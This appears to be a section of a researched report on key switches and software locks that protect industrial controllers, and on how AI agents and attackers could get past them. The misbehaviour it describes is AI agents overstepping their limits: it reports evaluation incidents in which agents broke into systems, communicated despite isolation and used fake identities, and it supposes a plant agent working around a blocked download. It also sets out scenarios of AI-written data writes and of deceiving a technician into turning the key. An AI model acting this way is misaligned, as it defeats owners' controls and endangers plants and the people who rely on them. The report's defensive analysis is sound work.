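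An AI agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR reported in August that many agents supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated and taken part in the break-in. OpenAI says its next model, Astra, was not involved. According to Mobile Europe, Anthropic has reported that Claude hacked three organisations during an evaluation.

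These agents were already trying to break into something because they were doing security tests, whereas an agent at a plant has more ordinary work. Suppose its owner tells it to have a new pump program running by six in the morning, and the download fails because the key is at RUN. The agent ought to report this and stop. But it might instead look for another way to make the pump behave as the new program would have, such as changing the stop value with a data write.

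The key is useful here because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. An agent can misread a written instruction not to load programs, or decide that it doesn't apply in a particular case. With a Rockwell controller at RUN, the download fails whatever the agent decides. The owner can also learn of the attempt if somebody reads the log.

Forescout considers an authorised agent taking the wrong action a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. Its own experiment is a fair example, because Claude was doing what the researchers had asked when it destroyed the WAGO controller. A key at RUN should stop an agent from loading a bad program by mistake, but it would probably not have saved that controller, because Claude's code was already running on it.

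No public reports describe an AI agent at a working plant trying to get around a mode switch, but few agents may have had the access to try.

### Waiting for a hardwired switch to open the line

Better AI weakens a hardwired switch less than it weakens any other barrier. The attacker has to find a line that the switch doesn't cover, or wait until somebody sets the switch to allow changes.

An attacker can wait without AI, but AI may change how much the attacker can do when the wait ends. An engineer might open the line for two hours to load a revised pump program that the attacker has never seen. To make a harmful change that nobody notices, the attacker has to understand that program and alter it before the engineer finishes. A skilled person could manage this at one plant, while an AI agent could perhaps do it in minutes and at many plants.

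Suppose an attacker has a foothold in 300 plants, each of which makes ten program changes a year. That gives the attacker 3,000 openings a year, or about eight a day, at hours the attacker can't predict. AI agents could be ready for every one, while a small human team would miss most of them.

The engineer is still much more likely to notice an unexpected restart or a second download during planned work than at three in the morning, unless an intruder on the workstation can hide it.

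No published incident shows AI waiting for a key or a hardwired switch in this way.

### Knowing which number to change

Data writes are the weakest point and have the most field evidence. The intruders with AI-written scripts have already written to data blocks on Siemens controllers. As long as a controller accepts outside writes, they can do this without a firmware flaw or anyone turning the key.

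Ignorance of the machinery has often held attackers back. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Kaspersky think many attempts to interfere with industrial systems look "timid, lazy, or clumsy". It argues that the few attacks that reach the machinery differ mainly in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. At one food plant, an attacker changed the central controller's password and locked the operators out, which takes no knowledge of how the plant makes food.

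The article adds that attackers now have tools to close this gap, and a language model is an obvious one. On the tank, a block of data may be little more than a list of numbers. An attacker who changes them at random will probably stop the pump or set off an alarm, but one who understands how tanks are usually controlled could work out that one number tracks the level and that a constant 90 is likely to be the trip limit. A model with a copy of the program, or a few days of readings, could do much of that reasoning for an attacker who has never seen a pump station.

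This makes well-chosen data writes more likely but no harder to block. A data write can't change a limit written as a constant, however well the sender understands the plant.

The agencies describe reading, testing and some writing, but no one has publicly reported harm or an AI-written script changing a safety limit at a working plant.

### Asking somebody to turn the key

An AI system can't turn a controller's key, but it can ask a person to do it. Suppose it messages a technician at the tank, posing as the contractor who maintains the controllers. It gives the right model and job number, claims that a serious flaw needs a firmware update by noon that day, and asks the technician to set the key to REMOTE.

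All of this could be true. Manufacturers published urgent fixes in 2026, a Rockwell controller blocks firmware updates when its switch is at RUN, and many small utilities let contractors work over the internet. The technician has no technical reason to refuse. An attacker who has read the plant's email can get the details right, and a language model can write a different message for every site.

The nearest evidence comes from an AISI test of seven models, in which AISI gave agents a cybersecurity problem to solve by themselves. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, including creating fake identities and targeting real software developers. Nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone outside the test.

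Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* explains that the agents had internet access and that some of their safeguards were off. AISI identified no real harm and said there was no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The test shows that an agent may approach real people under a false name to get a task done, but not that this would work on a technician with a key. Nobody seems to have reported a case where it did.

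Persuading people scales more slowly than exploiting a firmware flaw, because a different person must agree at each controller. If one technician in 50 complied, messages to 500 sites would unlock ten controllers, and some of the other 490 technicians would probably report the request. Shared contractors weaken this protection, because someone who takes over the email account of an integrator that serves 40 towns can write to all 40 from an address they trust.

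The usual defence is to call the contractor back before touching the key. The phone number has to come from somewhere an intruder can't edit, such as a printed sheet in the cabinet. At Petro Rabigh, intruders altered the company's contact lists, so a technician who looked up the contractor there could have called the attackers instead.

The plant's own agent might be able to get the key turned without deceiving anyone. If its download fails, it can report that the key is at RUN and ask someone to turn it. A technician who gets such requests every working day may agree out of habit.

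## How can a switch be designed and used so that it holds?

Many of the failures so far happened because people left keys in REMOTE or PROGRAM, dismissed a daily alarm, or kept safety limits writable. Owners and makers have remedies, but each leaves a gap, and none repairs a flaw in the firmware that reads the switch. The main security standard for industrial systems specifies a lockable hardware switch only for safety systems. Official guidance on AI in industrial plants doesn't mention switches.

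### An alarm when the key leaves RUN

In case someone forgets to turn the key back to RUN, the control program reads the key's position and shows an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is not in RUN. Dragos points out that this needs no extra equipment. Operators also know when maintenance is due, so they can recognise an unplanned turn of the key without waiting for a security team to call.

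According to ICS-CERT, Schneider recommends an alarm that covers only the PROGRAM position. The alarm should cover REMOTE too, because that position also leaves both Tricon and Rockwell controllers open to some changes.

The owner also has to choose whether the alarm clears itself when the key returns to RUN. If somebody turns the key at 3:00 a.m. and returns it at 3:10, a self-clearing alarm disappears then, and an operator who was away from the screen may never know the key moved. A retentive alarm stays until someone acknowledges it. Dragos leaves the choice to the plant and warns against adding so many alarms that operators ignore them. For a key that moves ten times a year, a retentive alarm seems clearly better.

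The alarm doesn't block anything, so code waiting for the key to turn could load a program before anyone reacts. Dragos suggests a second alarm that sounds if somebody disables the first, but an intruder who replaces the whole program could remove both. Running the alarm from a script on the operators' screens is weaker still, because intruders can reach and alter such scripts more easily than the controller's logic.

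A smaller gap is that, after a full download, the alarm Dragos describes for Rockwell controllers may not work until someone moves the key. The engineer should therefore turn the key once after the download and check that the alarm appears.

### Who holds the key

Removing the key guards against someone at the cabinet turning it without permission or in response to a convincing request. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on Schneider's advice to remove and secure the key, but the advice doesn't specify who should keep it.

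Someone other than the person who wants the change should probably hold the key. If the shift supervisor keeps it and hands it over only for an approved work order, an attacker posing as a contractor has to deceive two people. A sign-out book also records who had the key, which the switch cannot do.

Spare keys can defeat this arrangement, so the owner has to account for all of them and check whether one controller's key also fits the others.

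### Emerson's two locks

Emerson's DeltaV safety system combines a key with a software lock. Turning the key on one of its safety controllers only allows a user with the right privileges to unlock the controller by sending a command from a workstation. When customers asked why the key doesn't control the lock directly, as it does on many other safety controllers, Diaz replied that each kind of lock makes up for weaknesses in the other.

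| Situation | Key alone | Software lock alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote intruder has a stolen password | stays locked | intruder can unlock it | stays locked if the key is in the protected position |
| Somebody forgets to lock it again | stays open | can relock itself | can relock itself |
| Record of who unlocked it | no | yes | yes |
| Check of that person's privileges | no | yes | yes |
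| Insider has cabinet access and a privileged account | can unlock it | can unlock it | can unlock it |

The first four rows follow Diaz's list, and the last follows from the design. Emerson's white paper *DeltaV SIS and Cybersecurity* (2020) describes an option that partly protects against an insider. Up to five approvers can be named, and all of them must approve a piece of safety logic before anyone can download it. Editing the logic afterwards cancels the approval. This would be useful with an AI assistant because a late revision could not reach the controller under an earlier approval, but it can't ensure that the approvers read the code.

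The two locks also let the owner unlock less at a time. Emerson's *Defense-in-depth Approach Helps Prevent Unauthorized Changes in Safety Logic* (2022) gives the example of a transmitter that needs a new range. All messages to the safety controller pass through another device, which has its own lock. If that device stays locked, program downloads remain blocked while a technician changes the transmitter. Emerson argues that on a system with a single key, the same job would also expose the safety program.

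This is the maker's case for its own product, based on the locks' design rather than on published attempts to break them. It is convincing about stolen passwords and forgotten keys but weaker on firmware flaws, because Emerson describes the key as preventing an unlock command from working, not as breaking a circuit. A flaw in the controller's firmware might therefore let an attacker bypass both locks at once. Emerson's *DeltaV™ SIS Security & Networks*, a product page, says the physical layer "will prevent unauthorized changes" even if passwords are compromised, which is too strong if the attacker doesn't need a password.

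The key is also optional. Owners can enable or disable it for each safety controller, but nobody can disable it remotely. Buying the system therefore doesn't guarantee that both locks are in use.

### Locks that close themselves

With Emerson's timed unlock, the engineer chooses a period when sending the unlock command, and the controller locks itself when the time is up. If an engineer unlocks a controller for two hours at 4 p.m. on Friday and forgets about it, the program is open to change only until 6 p.m. Without the timer, it would still be open when the engineer came back at 8 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours after the unlock.

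Relocking restores only the software lock. If the key is still in the position that allows unlocking, an intruder with a stolen account can send another unlock command. Someone at the plant therefore still has to notice where the key was left and turn it back.

Emerson offers two ways to avoid this. The technician can return the key to the protected position as soon as the engineer has sent the timed command, and the controller stays unlocked until the time runs out. Alternatively, a single-unlock feature uses a set sequence of key movements to let the controller accept one unlock command with the key already back in the protected position. With either method, nobody has to return to the cabinet when the work is finished.

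The drawback is that the key's position no longer shows whether the controller is locked. An alarm tied to the key would clear while the program was still open to change, so the alarm should be tied to the state of the lock instead. The user also chooses how long the controller stays unlocked, and someone tired of unlocking it may choose a whole week.

### A short list of writable values

A controller with its key at RUN often still accepts data writes, and earlier examples used constants and caps to protect the tank's limits. In newer versions of Emerson's system, engineers can make a value writable, not writable, or writable only while the controller is unlocked.

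The last of these settings would suit the tank's trip limit. An engineer could unlock the controller and lower the limit from 90% to 85% without loading a new program, but a message that arrived while the controller was locked could not raise the limit to 99%.

Owners also need to restrict bypasses. A bypass makes a safety function ignore an instrument while a technician works on it, so bypassing the tank's level transmitter disables the high-level trip without changing the program. Emerson warns that if a safety controller relies on the ordinary control system to manage bypasses, an attacker can disable the safety controller by setting several bypasses. Emerson's system can limit each safety function to one bypass and show an alarm while the bypass is active. It can also remove the bypass after a set time, even if nobody can reach the engineering workstation.

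The values that stay writable still need limits. In Emerson's system, the user has to confirm every write to the safety system within 30 seconds, which helps against corrupted messages and user mistakes. But an AI agent that can operate the workstation could probably confirm its own request.

### What IEC 62443 and the guidance on AI require

IEC 62443 is the main series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-2 covers components such as controllers. It sets requirements for user accounts, integrity checks and resistance to tampering, but it doesn't appear to require a mode switch. It mentions physical keys as one of several ways to prove a user's identity. At the highest of its four security levels, two people must approve actions that could seriously affect the process.

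These requirements may change. A draft European amendment would delete the separate clause on embedded devices, which include controllers, according to a contents list from the Greek standards body (ELOT, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026*, 2026).

Part 2-4 does cover physical switches, but only for safety systems. It applies to the integrators and maintenance companies that work on a plant. They must be able to turn a safety system's configuration mode off, so that nobody can change the configuration. The basic requirement accepts either a physical or a software lock. Two enhancements go further:

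- The safety system has a hardware control that someone can physically lock, such as a key switch with a removable key.
- An independent third party can verify that nobody can change the configuration while that control is locked.

The current edition, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2023), has no significant technical changes from the previous one. The independent check is probably the most valuable part, because it tests what the switch blocks instead of relying on the maker's description. But this rule does not cover the ordinary controllers that intruders reprogrammed in 2026.

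Part 2-4 also requires contractors' staff to know and follow the owner's rules for managing changes. This would help a small utility whose contractors work over the internet, if the utility has such rules and its contract requires the standard.

The guidance on AI is newer and less specific. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the United States and Australia. It doesn't mention mode switches, keys or write-protect jumpers.

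The agencies' advice still fits well with a key at RUN. They say owners should put an AI system's recommendations through their existing process for managing changes, and limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Where AI updates control logic, they want a person to be able to intervene at certain points. A key at RUN creates such a point for program changes on many controllers, so the agencies missed an opportunity by leaving it out.

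CISA and its partners also recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system instead of giving the system a standing connection into it. An assistant set up this way couldn't load a program even if somebody left the key at REMOTE.

### One change from request to relocking

Suppose a Rockwell controller with its key at RUN runs the tank's pump. The operators want a warning if the pump has run for ten minutes and the level hasn't risen. An AI assistant with no connection to the controller drafts the new logic on a copy of the project. A second engineer reads every changed line and tests the program on a spare controller, including what happens when the transmitter fails. The change record lists the assistant separately from the engineers, in line with the agencies' advice to give AI its own identity in logs.

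The key stays with the shift supervisor until the day of the change.

| Time | What happens | Key | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:30 | engineer reads the controller's program with a clean second computer and compares it with the last approved copy | RUN, held by the supervisor | off |
| 10:00 | supervisor checks the work order, tells the operators and signs out the key | RUN | off |
| 10:10 | technician turns the key at the cabinet | REMOTE | on, as expected |
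| 10:15 | engineer loads the change as an online edit and checks it | REMOTE | on |
| 10:30 | technician turns the key back and removes it | RUN | still showing |
| 10:35 | engineer reads the program again with the second computer and compares it with the new approved copy | RUN | still showing |
| 11:20 | technician, having watched the tank fill, returns the key | RUN, held by the supervisor | supervisor clears it |

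The comparison at 9:30 shows whether somebody had already changed the program. If the program differs from the approved copy, work stops and the supervisor keeps the key until someone explains the difference.

The engineer checks the edit before the technician locks the controller, as US agencies advise, so that a mistake doesn't require another trip to the cabinet. The comparison at 10:35 is still necessary because another change could have arrived after that check but before the technician turned the key. Both comparisons with the second computer include stored values such as the pump's stop level, because a Rockwell controller accepts data writes in RUN.

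The alarm is retentive, so it stays on the screen after the key returns to RUN. The supervisor clears it only after getting the key back and seeing that the comparison matched. The program was open to change for 20 minutes.

Emerson describes a similar order for its system. A user with limited privileges logs in with a smart card and a PIN, and an approver must be logged in to approve the download. The controller is also protected by a software lock and a physical key.

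Both procedures have limits. The second engineer may share the assistant's mistaken idea of how the transmitter fails, and altered firmware could send back a clean copy of the program while the controller runs a different one.

### Site visits, emergencies and lost online edits

Adding one warning with this procedure takes several people most of a morning, and many small water utilities don't have a supervisor, a technician and two engineers. They can still split the job between the utility's operator, who keeps and turns the key, and the contractor, who loads the program. Neither can then make the change alone, although someone still has to drive to the station.

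Delay in an emergency is a more serious objection. Suppose a faulty program leaves the pump off at 2 a.m. and the station is an hour's drive away. With the key at RUN, nobody can load a correction until somebody gets there. An operator may be able to restart the pump with a data write, but only if the program allows it.

The safety controller can cut power to the pump without a download, so making the plant safe should not depend on one. The delay therefore mainly reduces output or disrupts service to customers. That can still be serious for a water utility, so it needs a way to run the pump by hand, and perhaps someone living nearby who has access to the key.

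Engineers also object that RUN blocks online edits. On a Rockwell controller, however, turning the key from RUN to REMOTE leaves the program running, according to the Rockwell documentation that Dragos quotes, so an online edit requires a trip to the cabinet but not a shutdown.

The objection is stronger while engineers are commissioning a new plant, when they may edit the program dozens of times a day. Leaving the key at REMOTE is reasonable then, if the controller is not connected to outside networks and someone has set a date for returning the key to RUN.

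### Turning the key from a distance

A remotely operated key would avoid the drive to an unstaffed station. No maker seems to sell one under that name, but an Emerson firewall comes close. It blocks the unlock command before it reaches the safety controller. Someone can open the firewall with a pushbutton on the device or through a discrete input, a terminal that detects whether an outside contact is on or off.

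Emerson treats both as requiring someone to be there in person. For the input, that depends on what the owner connects to it.

| What opens the firewall | What a remote intruder would need | What the owner gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| button on the device | help from somebody at the cabinet | unlocking without a visit |
| button in a staffed control room, on its own wire | help from somebody in the control room | a person at the cabinet during the change |
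| relay that staff operate over a network or modem | access to the relay | the physical barrier |

The control-room button is a sensible compromise for a large site. It would have saved the ten-minute walk at Petro Rabigh, and an intruder on the network still couldn't press it. But it makes unlocking so easy that operators may do it whenever somebody asks.

A relay on a network is another software lock. If it has its own modem, its own account and a timer that closes it again, an intruder has to break into two systems instead of one. For a remote pump station, this setup is better than leaving the key at REMOTE all year, but much weaker than a key that someone must turn by hand. An AI agent that could reach the relay could unlock the controller itself, so the owner would have to keep the agent off the relay's network.
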